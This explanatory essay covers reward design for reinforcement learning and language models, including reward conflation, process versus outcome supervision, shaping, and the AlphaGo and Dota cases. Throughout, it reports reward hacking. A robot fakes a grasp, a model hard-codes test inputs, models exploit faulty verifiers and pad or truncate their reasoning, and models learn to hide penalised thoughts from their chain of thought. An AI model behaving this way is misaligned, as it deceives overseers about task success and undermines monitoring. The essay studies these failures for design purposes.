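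The designers' bonus of 2 was only a fiftieth of the reward for reaching the terminal goal. It was still worth gaming because the agent could collect it at every step but could reach the goal only about once in 102 steps.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as mixing up a state's reward with its value, which depends on the rewards that are likely to follow. If r is the true reward and V* is the value under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward, then a proxy reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β when

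c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*,

where c is a positive number and k is any constant. These two only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect its best policy. With the figures above, a β of just over 0.02 makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

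They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and are easy to revisit, but their own reward is well below average.

Value is also the ideal potential in potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is the change in value, so an agent that stays in the same state gets no extra reward. If the reward is instead the value itself, the agent receives it again at every step, even while staying in place.

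Designers can make this mistake without choosing any bonus. Many developers learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A person may prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, but the learning method assumes they compared only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each comparison covers a single step from the same state, and people account for future value in this way, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

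Marklund and colleagues see a likely example of conflation in earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real environments. They leave a more general result to future work.

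### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, design rewards for a simple task. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

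Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A sparse reward, given only when the agent wasn't hungry, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent added other rewards. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

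Of the 30 participants' final rewards, 16 (53 per cent) failed to represent the task in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under 25 of the rewards did as well as the best policy under the sparse reward, but this fell to 14 when food and water were in opposite corners. Eleven rewards would therefore have passed a test in the easier layouts and failed in a harder one.

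One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and chose these rewards:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The best policy under this ranking is to drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent that stays by the water collects 0.3 on most steps. If it goes to find food, it soon becomes thirsty and loses a point on nearly every step of the walk back. The participant had rewarded quenching thirst, which was a means to eating, and the agent could collect that reward far more easily than it could eat.

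Of the participants, 83 per cent ranked states by how good they were, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over an episode. Booth and colleagues consider this the main reason the rewards failed.

They also found that designers fit rewards to a particular algorithm. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that did significantly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward counted as significantly better if it gave at least 20,000 extra steps without hunger out of a million steps of training. That threshold is fairly low, so the percentage may overstate the problem.

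The computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did on the true task during training, then ranked them again after changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order. A dense reward that worked well in one project may therefore be a poor guide to what agents will do under different settings. They recommend writing down two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the agent learn it. They studied only one small task, but more complex tasks would probably give designers more ways to go wrong.

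### Whether a sparse reward is safer

Agents can game a sparse reward too, if they can fool the final check. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by putting its gripper between the object and the camera. An agent in the SpecBench experiments that had to write a compiler (a program that translates code) produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded only for the format of its answers to questions about charts. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

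There is also no general theoretical guarantee against gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a pair of rewards unhackable if a policy change that increases one can never decrease the other. If the agent can use any policy, including stochastic ones, this holds only when one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. The result applies to both sparse and dense rewards. It shows that harmful policy changes exist, but not that training will find them.

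A dense reward gives designers more chances to make a mistake. If each rule in a reward independently has a 2 per cent chance of containing an exploitable error, a reward with 20 rules has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one. The rules can also interact, as they did for the agent that kept drinking. Language models also game learned rewards for single reasoning steps, and some hacks span several steps that each look harmless.

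An agent can often find errors in dense rewards more easily than errors in sparse ones. The robot in the key task gets 0.5 the first time it picks up the key, and training can build on that reward to produce the loop of repeated pickups. To exploit a faulty sensor at the door, the robot would first have to fool the sensor by chance, and it would learn nothing from its attempts until it did. A capable language model may not have to find an exploit by chance, because it can read the tests or guess how they work.

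A final reward also limits how much the agent can gain from an error in the check that grants it, since the agent collects the reward at most once per episode. The error is no less serious, because an agent that can fool the only check has no remaining reason to do the task. But designers can concentrate on making that check reliable. If they add a bonus for picking up the key, they also have to consider what happens when the robot drops the key, how often it can pick the key up again, and whether it still gains by going to the door.

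## Rewarding reasoning steps or only final answers in language models

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can reward the model only for the final answer (an outcome reward) or for each step of the working (a process reward). Outcome rewards are easy to compute in mathematics because a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Checking the working is harder, so developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to do it.

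### Teaching a model to mark steps

A process reward model estimates the probability that the latest step is correct, given the problem and the working so far. It learns from labelled steps. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most labels come from human annotators or sampled continuations.

Human annotators typically mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Developers can also score steps automatically by having a language model finish the solution many times from the same point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step 3 but only 1 of 8 after step 4, step 3 scores 0.75 and step 4 scores 0.125. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from proofs that a program called Lean has checked step by step.

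Human labels depend on whether a step is correct, while the success rate of continuations estimates the state value at that point in the solution. A true but useless step can therefore get a good label from a human, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, even if the solution is not on the right path. A wrong step can get a good score from continuations if the model usually corrects the mistake later.

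Developers can use the finished process reward model to choose the best of many answers or to supply rewards during training. In the training method from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the last token of each step receives a reward based on that step's score, and all other tokens receive 0. This method adds reward as well as changing how credit is assigned, so it can change which answers score best.

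### Similar answers but different working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the model learned from final answers alone. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which the researchers counted as process supervision. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among the correct answers, how often the working contained a mistake.

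Each version generated 96 solutions to every problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on human labels for 9,856 steps.

| How the model learned | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty working among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
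| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers and training on full solutions led to similar final-answer error rates, although final answers needed only one to four tokens of human-written text per problem and full solutions needed hundreds. The reasoning was much worse when the model learned only from final answers. In one case it correctly answered that a man needs 12 face masks for two days, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

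The figures for faulty working are imprecise, because annotators checked only 200 solutions per method and often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent could be as low as 7.9 if both annotators had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7 if one was enough.

The reward model trained on final answers also proved good at assessing steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. Using this reward model for reinforcement learning, instead of rewarding final answers directly, reduced the rate of faulty working from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

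### OpenAI's larger comparison

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution the step labels added only the location of that mistake to what a final-answer label already showed.

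For labelling, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but scored highly under their current process reward model. From smaller experiments, they estimated that these labels were about 2.6 times as useful as labels for randomly chosen solutions.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested reward models by having each one pick the best of many solutions to a problem. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

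The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of human annotators. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. They attribute this to easier credit assignment, because a model that gets only a single "wrong" label for a long solution has to infer where the error is.

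However, this experiment used the two reward models only to select among solutions from a fixed model, not to train that model by reinforcement learning. A model in training can adapt its answers to a scorer's weaknesses, so training is a much harder test of the scorer than selecting from a fixed set.

### Why developers turned to checkable answers

By 2025, developers were training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Several prominent models relied on verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the final result against a known answer or a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, received rewards for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

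DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling is too expensive to scale up.
3. A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process.

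*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) offers some support for the second reason, citing findings that process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in two standard datasets.

The third reason applies to learned reward models that judge outcomes as well as those that judge reasoning steps, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it used learned models of human preferences. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

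DeepSeek accepts that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which fits OpenAI's results. It also says its failures don't prove the approach can't work. DeepSeek gives no figures for these attempts, so its account is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

DeepSeek based the reward on the final answer and left the form of the reasoning open, because it thought that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The model learned to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, which DeepSeek later addressed partly by adding a reward for consistent language. DeepSeek could have predicted that training would favour correct answers, but the reward gave it little basis for predicting what the reasoning would look like.

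### Padding, packing and never finishing

Developers have to combine the step scores into one reward, and how they do this determines what the model can exploit. The table uses invented scores for three answers to the same problem. The plain answer has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The padded answer adds four obvious statements that score 1 each. The packed answer puts everything into a single step that scores 0.9.

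| Rule for combining scores | Plain | Padded | Packed | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.3 | 7.3 | 0.9 | Padded |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 | Padded |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.90 | Packed |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Packed |

None of the four rules favours the plain answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. Adding these logarithms ranks answers the same way as multiplying the probabilities, so this would also favour the packed answer.

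In training, models have gamed rewards both by writing more steps and by writing fewer. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward, the reward and the number of steps rose together throughout training. With a different reward and no penalty on the number of steps, models came to write single-step solutions. Models also gamed a learned judge of the whole answer by adding extra solutions after the first, until the researchers set strict format rules.

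Cheng and colleagues found that adding up step scores made training collapse almost immediately, because a model could score more by stopping after its plan than by finishing the answer. In one of their examples, a nine-step answer began with three planning steps, which scored 2.71 in total. The next six steps did the calculation, and the process reward model marked some of them as mistakes, which lowered the total to 2.54. Models trained this way did learn to plan without solving anything.

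Cheng and colleagues instead give every step up to and including the worst one that step's score as its return, and give later steps a return of zero. In the example, this lowers the probability of the whole answer instead of reinforcing the plan. With this rule, training on step rewards matched training on verifiable rewards in about 30 per cent as many training steps. However, they also saw answers shrink to one step or none, and had to adjust how they calculated advantages.

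Agents that use tools can game step rewards by never finishing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent that earned rewards for individual actions and kept filling in form fields without submitting the form. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received a fixed mixture of process and outcome rewards. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. In both cases, the designers had rewarded useful steps so generously that finishing became less important.

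*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) considers outcome rewards the most resistant to gaming because they are checked against the truth, but that check can fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a faulty checker of final results. The share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs showed the same pattern. The checker already accepted many of the starting model's wrong answers, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. A model that rarely produced such answers might have taken much longer to learn to exploit the checker.

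### Tying step rewards to the result

Developers have tried to keep the faster learning that step rewards can bring while basing the model's eventual behaviour on the final result. Cheng and colleagues added 10 per cent verifiable rewards to their step rewards. This reduced the gaming further and produced their best model, which averaged 53.3 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks.

Another option is to use step rewards early in training and then withdraw them. The researchers working on the video-editing agent reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on outcomes. This avoided the damage but was hardly better than using no step rewards.

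Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. Their agent writes a short assessment of its own progress before each action. A positive assessment gives a reward of 0.1 and a negative one gives a penalty of 0.1. The researchers introduced this reward only after 40 training steps, when the assessments had become more reliable, and phased it out between steps 70 and 80. They removed it because it isn't potential-based and could otherwise shift the final policy away from the real task.

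A model with 4 billion parameters completed 86.7 per cent of household tasks in ALFWorld when trained with GRPO alone, 91.4 per cent when it also wrote assessments without being rewarded for them, and 96.9 per cent when it was rewarded for them. On the shopping tasks in WebShop, the success rates were 71.9, 77.3 and 78.1 per cent, so writing the assessments accounted for 5.4 of the 6.2 points gained.

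A third approach is to pay for good steps only when the result is also good. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for programming tasks, Posterior-GRPO, in which the process reward depends on how the code runs. As a simple version, suppose the reward is

R = outcome × (1 + 0.2 × step score),

where the outcome is 0 or 1 and the step score lies between 0 and 1. A failed attempt then gets nothing however good its steps look, and a successful one gets between 1 and 1.2. Among correct answers, the model is rewarded for preferring the better working. This gives designers some influence over a choice that a plain outcome reward leaves open.

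Even with the gate, a model that solves fewer problems can earn a higher average reward. A model that always succeeds with steps rated 0 averages 1, while one that succeeds 85 per cent of the time with perfect steps averages 1.02. The gate also doesn't help a model that never succeeds, since every reward is still 0. *What Broke & Why* found this with its web agent. It recommends keeping small rewards for valid structure and safe behaviour even in failed attempts, rewarding progress only when a program can verify it, and giving the remaining bonuses only when the attempt succeeds.

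Developers can also replace the learned scorer with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step against rules for the inputs and outputs of that kind of operation. This avoids the weaknesses of a learned scorer, but it only works where someone can write such rules, and a step can satisfy them without being sensible.

### Whether approved reasoning is the real reasoning

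OpenAI argued in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that process supervision, which rewards each reasoning step, had an alignment benefit as well as producing better results. In its view, this method teaches a model to reason in ways that people approve of, whereas rewarding only the outcome might reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. OpenAI said that in mathematics the tax was negative, meaning that process supervision improved performance.

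OpenAI's experiment tested only the part of this claim about performance. It showed that a process reward model was better at picking correct answers, but not how training on step rewards affects a model's reasoning. Lightman and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody knew how far their results would apply beyond mathematics.

Uesato and colleagues had annotators check the models' working. A model trained by reinforcement learning against step labels had faulty working in 3.8 per cent of its correct answers. A model trained from the same starting point against a reward model that was itself trained on final answers did about as well, at 3.4 per cent. Both had first learned from human solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that rewarding steps is necessary, but it does suggest that some guidance about the working, even indirect, makes the text more acceptable to human readers.

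Reasoning steps that annotators accept may still not show how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning happens inside the neural network and the written steps don't necessarily represent it. A model could settle on an answer early and then write a standard derivation that leads to it. Annotators would approve every step, but those steps would not help them predict what the model would do on a problem where its hidden method failed. To find out whether the steps affect the answer, researchers would have to test them, for example by altering one and seeing whether the answer changes.

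Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. If a judge penalises certain thoughts in the text, the model can increase its reward by changing its behaviour or by leaving those thoughts out while behaving as before. The judge receives the same text in both cases. Researchers have found that models can learn to omit the thoughts without changing their behaviour, so penalising them may remove the signs of a problem that designers hoped to find in the text.

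When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it judged only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. When it trained the model to be harmless, it judged the reasoning as well. Judging only the summary leaves the reasoning freer to vary and puts less pressure on the model to make it look good. Judging the reasoning too discourages harmful content there, but it also makes a clean chain of thought weaker evidence that the model has no harmful tendencies.

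A similar problem can affect tests of the finished model. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey of language-model agents that the step scores used in training and those used in evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If both sets of scores favour steps that look careful, an agent that learned to pad its work will do well in both. Checking the final results separately would expose the padding if it led to failures, as it did for the video-editing agent.

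## What designer knowledge in the reward adds and costs in capability

Rewarding an agent for intermediate steps builds the designers' idea of a good route into the objective. This usually makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict, but it can also make the agent less capable by ruling out better routes that the designers didn't think of. Some designer knowledge doesn't reduce capability, because it only helps the agent find a solution sooner.

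### Sparing the vase or leaving the key

A small penalty for breaking the vase, such as 0.2, reduces the number of best solutions to the key task from 4,900 to 1,156. The penalty lets the designers predict what will happen to the vase, and it doesn't slow the robot.

Suppose a wall divides the room and the vase stands in the only gap, on the centre square. With γ = 1, every successful run breaks the vase and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is better than the 0 for standing still. If the penalty is above 1, success earns less than 0, and the best policy is to leave the key where it is. With γ = 0.99, that policy becomes best at a penalty of about 0.88, because the vase breaks 13 steps before the final reward arrives and discounting shrinks the penalty less than the reward.

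A robot that always refuses is very predictable, and refusing is also correct if the designers value the vase more than the key. But if they chose the penalty with the open room in mind, they have unintentionally kept the robot from doing the task at all.

Even the smaller penalty can interfere with learning in the divided room. A half-trained robot that breaks the vase in every run and succeeds in 10 per cent of them averages 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 it gets for standing still. Until its success rate passes 20 per cent, training discourages it from going through the gap.

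### Knowledge that shortens the search

A robot that acts at random completes the key task about once in 40 million episodes, but it picks up the key in about one in 200. A potential that is higher when the robot holds the key therefore gives it useful feedback much sooner.

Bahrpeyma summarises a theory by Laud and DeJong that explains the benefit through the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. For the robot's first move, rewarding the pick-up cuts this from 17 decisions to 9. When the reward horizon is short, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano added shaped rewards to a method that explores unfamiliar states. They proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience the agent needs, and their experiments showed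 the same gain with no loss in final performance.

These results depend on which shaping reward is used. Bahrpeyma points out that proving shaping preserves the best policy doesn't prove that it helps. In a grid-world experiment from *RECREG* (2026), an automatically generated potential-based reward destabilised one learning method so badly that the agent settled on the safest policy, which earned no reward. Another shaping reward improved both safety and performance with the same method.

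The largest test of designer knowledge in a reward is OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base, and a typical game takes the agent about 20,000 steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the reward, which the team wrote at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game. A win earned 5 points, and the agent also gained or lost points for gold, experience, health, deaths and damage to buildings. The reward loosely followed potential-based shaping, but without the guarantee that the added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none.

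Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. The version that beat the champions had much more training, so the gap between its rating and the smaller version's doesn't measure the effect of the reward. The smaller version consistently beat the hand-written program, which surprised the researchers, but it needed far more experience than a comparable version with the shaped reward. It played worse early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

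An earlier version for games of one against one gave a similar result. OpenAI (2018) found that training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower and levelled off for a while in the middle. The agent reached a rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best version with a shaped reward. (Ratings from the two games aren't comparable.)

The shaped reward made some of OpenAI Five's behaviour foreseeable, such as its pursuit of gold and buildings, but it left much of the strategy open. OpenAI observed that the agent gave support characters a lot of early gold and experience, although human teams usually put them last. Another model learned to obstruct the advance of computer-controlled units, a technique called creep blocking, without the special reward that the team had previously used to teach it.

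Berner and colleagues also found a small sign that the shaped reward limited performance. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 per cent of games against the original. Both agents earned about the same shaped reward, which the team believes is why training never found the improvement. They couldn't explain why setting the parameters to zero helped when changing them randomly made the agent worse.

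This evidence supports using a shaped reward when experience is limited, because the agent played much better after the same amount of training. It is weaker evidence about an agent with unlimited training. The two runs in the main Dota comparison also had different horizons (180 seconds with the shaped reward, one hour with the win-or-loss reward), so the reward was not the only difference between them.

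### Knowledge that narrows the choice

The vase penalty was free in the open room because the solutions it ruled out were no better than the others. Suppose instead that the designers like the robot to follow the walls, and raise the final reward by 10 per cent for runs in which it does. They don't know about a passage under the floor that shortens the trip to four moves each way. With γ = 0.99, the return is:

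| Route | Steps | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the walls | 17 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Through the passage | 9 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The bonus makes the robot's route easy to predict but nearly doubles the time it takes. This trades capability for predictability, because the reward steers the robot away from a route that is better by the designers' own standard. If the bonus were below about 8 per cent, the robot would use the passage, so a weak preference can settle ties without overriding a large improvement.

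DeepSeek accepted a small trade of this kind when it trained R1 to stop mixing languages in its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the extra reward as the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

R(language) = (number of words in the target language) / (total number of words).

DeepSeek added its language-consistency reward directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, writing a fifth of the reasoning in another language lowers the reward by 0.2. Mixing languages that much therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

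DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The reward kept the language of the model's reasoning consistent, whereas without it the model gradually mixed languages more. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark but worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek calls the loss slight but gives no figure, and it didn't run the comparison on the full-sized R1. The loss may be limited to certain tasks. The gain is also limited, since developers can predict which language the model will use but not how it will reason.

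### Move 37

Some moves look wrong to experts but turn out to be good, and a reward based on expert opinion would discourage them. The usual example is Move 37 from the second game of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, helped win the game and upset centuries of conventional wisdom. According to the professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, the figure was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move.

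Suppose AlphaGo had received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, minus 0.05 for each move that human experts would almost never play. An unusual move would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points. Many good moves gain less than that, so the agent would play more conventionally and win less often. Training an agent to seek a supervisor's approval for each step can similarly make it less capable if the supervisor doesn't see why an unusual step is good.

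Nobody trained AlphaGo with such a penalty, so Move 37 illustrates the capability that might be lost but doesn't measure the loss. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Based on human play, it gave Move 37 a very low probability, but this was only a starting point for its search, and the prospect of winning could outweigh it. A penalty in the reward, by contrast, would have been part of what AlphaGo was trained to maximise.

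A move's rarity isn't a sign of its quality or of a machine's originality. Lee's Move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, had the same estimated probability as AlphaGo's Move 37, 1 in 10,000. Designers couldn't have relied on AlphaGo to find Move 37. Bailey argues in the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such a move by playing against itself. Training involves chance, so a second copy trained on the same human games might never have tried similar moves.

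### AlphaGo Zero and the bitter lesson

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, started from random play and learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

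Both versions were rewarded only for winning, so the result isn't evidence about sparse and dense rewards. They differed in whether they also learned from human games, and in many other ways. Silver and colleagues found that a newer kind of network improved playing strength by over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Combining two networks into one added about another 600. The 100 wins therefore reflect better engineering as well as the absence of human games.

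AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same algorithm and network design, but also human games and hand-made input features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design solely to imitate expert moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

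Imitation thus produced a weaker player whose moves were closer to what an expert would expect. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later preferred variations that people hadn't known. It also learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, much later in its training, so an expert would have been a poor judge of what it could already do.

The case for leaving out human knowledge applies well beyond Go. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation have ultimately been the most effective by a large margin, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers build in what they know about a problem to get better results soon, but much more computation becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical project takes.

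On this view, the shaped reward for one-against-one Dota only saved time, because cheaper computation would eventually have made it unnecessary. If the price of computation halved every two years, a method ten times slower would cost as much to run in about seven years as the faster method costs now. But the agent trained without the shaped reward also stopped improving for a while, so more computation might not have been enough. OpenAI Five fits the lesson only in part. OpenAI had expected long horizons to require new kinds of algorithm, but found that a standard one worked at a large enough scale. However, the reward it used contained a lot of human knowledge.

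Replying to Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) accepts that computation and general methods keep winning but asks for which problems this holds. He suggests that tools designed for other problems might teach a different lesson. Go has exact rules, unlimited practice games and an undisputed result. An agent in a workplace may have none of these, in which case it can't replace human knowledge with millions of games.

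Sutton's argument is also about performance on a given objective, but some designer knowledge is about what the objective should be. If breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward, the robot has no incentive to avoid breaking it, however much computation it uses. The lesson is a good reason to avoid rewarding particular methods of reaching a goal, but a much weaker reason to leave side effects that the designers care about out of the reward.

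### Knowledge that is wrong

Wrong knowledge in a reward can reduce capability without any benefit to the designers, though sometimes it does no harm. Suppose the designers think the key is in one of the two corners between the door and the key's real corner, and add a single bonus of 0.3 for visiting it. The robot can pass through that corner on a shortest route, so 139 of the 4,900 quickest solutions remain best, and the mistake makes the robot more predictable without slowing it down. If visiting the corner instead required four extra moves, the whole trip would take 21 steps, one over the limit, and a bonus above 1 would make the robot skip the key. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which trajectories score best.

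OpenAI Five's designers added one piece of knowledge that proved largely unnecessary. Dota's map has three main paths, called lanes, and early agents gathered all five characters in a single lane. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers therefore randomly assigned each character to certain lanes and deducted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere. At the start of a game, a character lost about 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, nearly twice the reward for a win. Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without these assignments and found little benefit.

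The penalty could have been much more harmful if the designers had enforced one fixed arrangement throughout every game. Because the assignments varied and the penalty stopped at a random time in each game, the agent still experienced many arrangements and played without the rule.

Other mistakes do prevent an agent from learning the task, as when the robot arm trained on a distance reward learned not to touch the box. Once this behaviour appeared, it may have been easy to predict that the arm would repeat it, but the designers had wanted the arm to move the box to the target. Predictability is useful to designers when they can foresee an agent's behaviour before training and find it acceptable.

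### Shaping that fades out

Designers can try to keep the early help and avoid the lasting cost by removing the extra reward during training. At training step k, the agent receives

original reward + wₖ × extra reward,

where the weight wₖ starts at 1 and falls to 0. Once it reaches 0, the objective is the original one. Potential-based shaping doesn't need to fade, because it leaves the best policies unchanged throughout. Other bonuses do, and the agent may keep habits it formed while they lasted.

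Those habits can be useful in the open room. If the robot learns to spare the vase from a penalty that fades, its routes are still among the best when the penalty is gone. The reward no longer protects the vase, but it gives the robot no reason to change its route. In the room with the hidden passage, the same persistence is harmful. After the wall bonus fades, the passage is the better route, but the robot can only discover this by trying it. If the passage takes four moves that the trained robot makes only 1 per cent of the time each, it will get through about once in 100 million episodes.

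For language models, the outcome also depends on the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Suppose the starting policy, which is also the reference, picks evenly among the 4,900 quickest solutions and so spares the vase 24 per cent of the time. With a vase penalty of 0.2 and a drift penalty of strength β = 0.05, ideal training would multiply the odds of sparing the vase by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the share to 94 per cent. If the designers then remove the vase penalty and continue training, the ideal share returns to 24 per cent under the original reference but stays at 94 per cent if they have made the newly trained policy the reference.

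When DeepSeek trained R1, it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. Under a schedule like that, a temporary reward can have a lasting effect on behaviour that the final reward doesn't determine. To predict that behaviour, designers need to know the earlier rewards as well as the final one.

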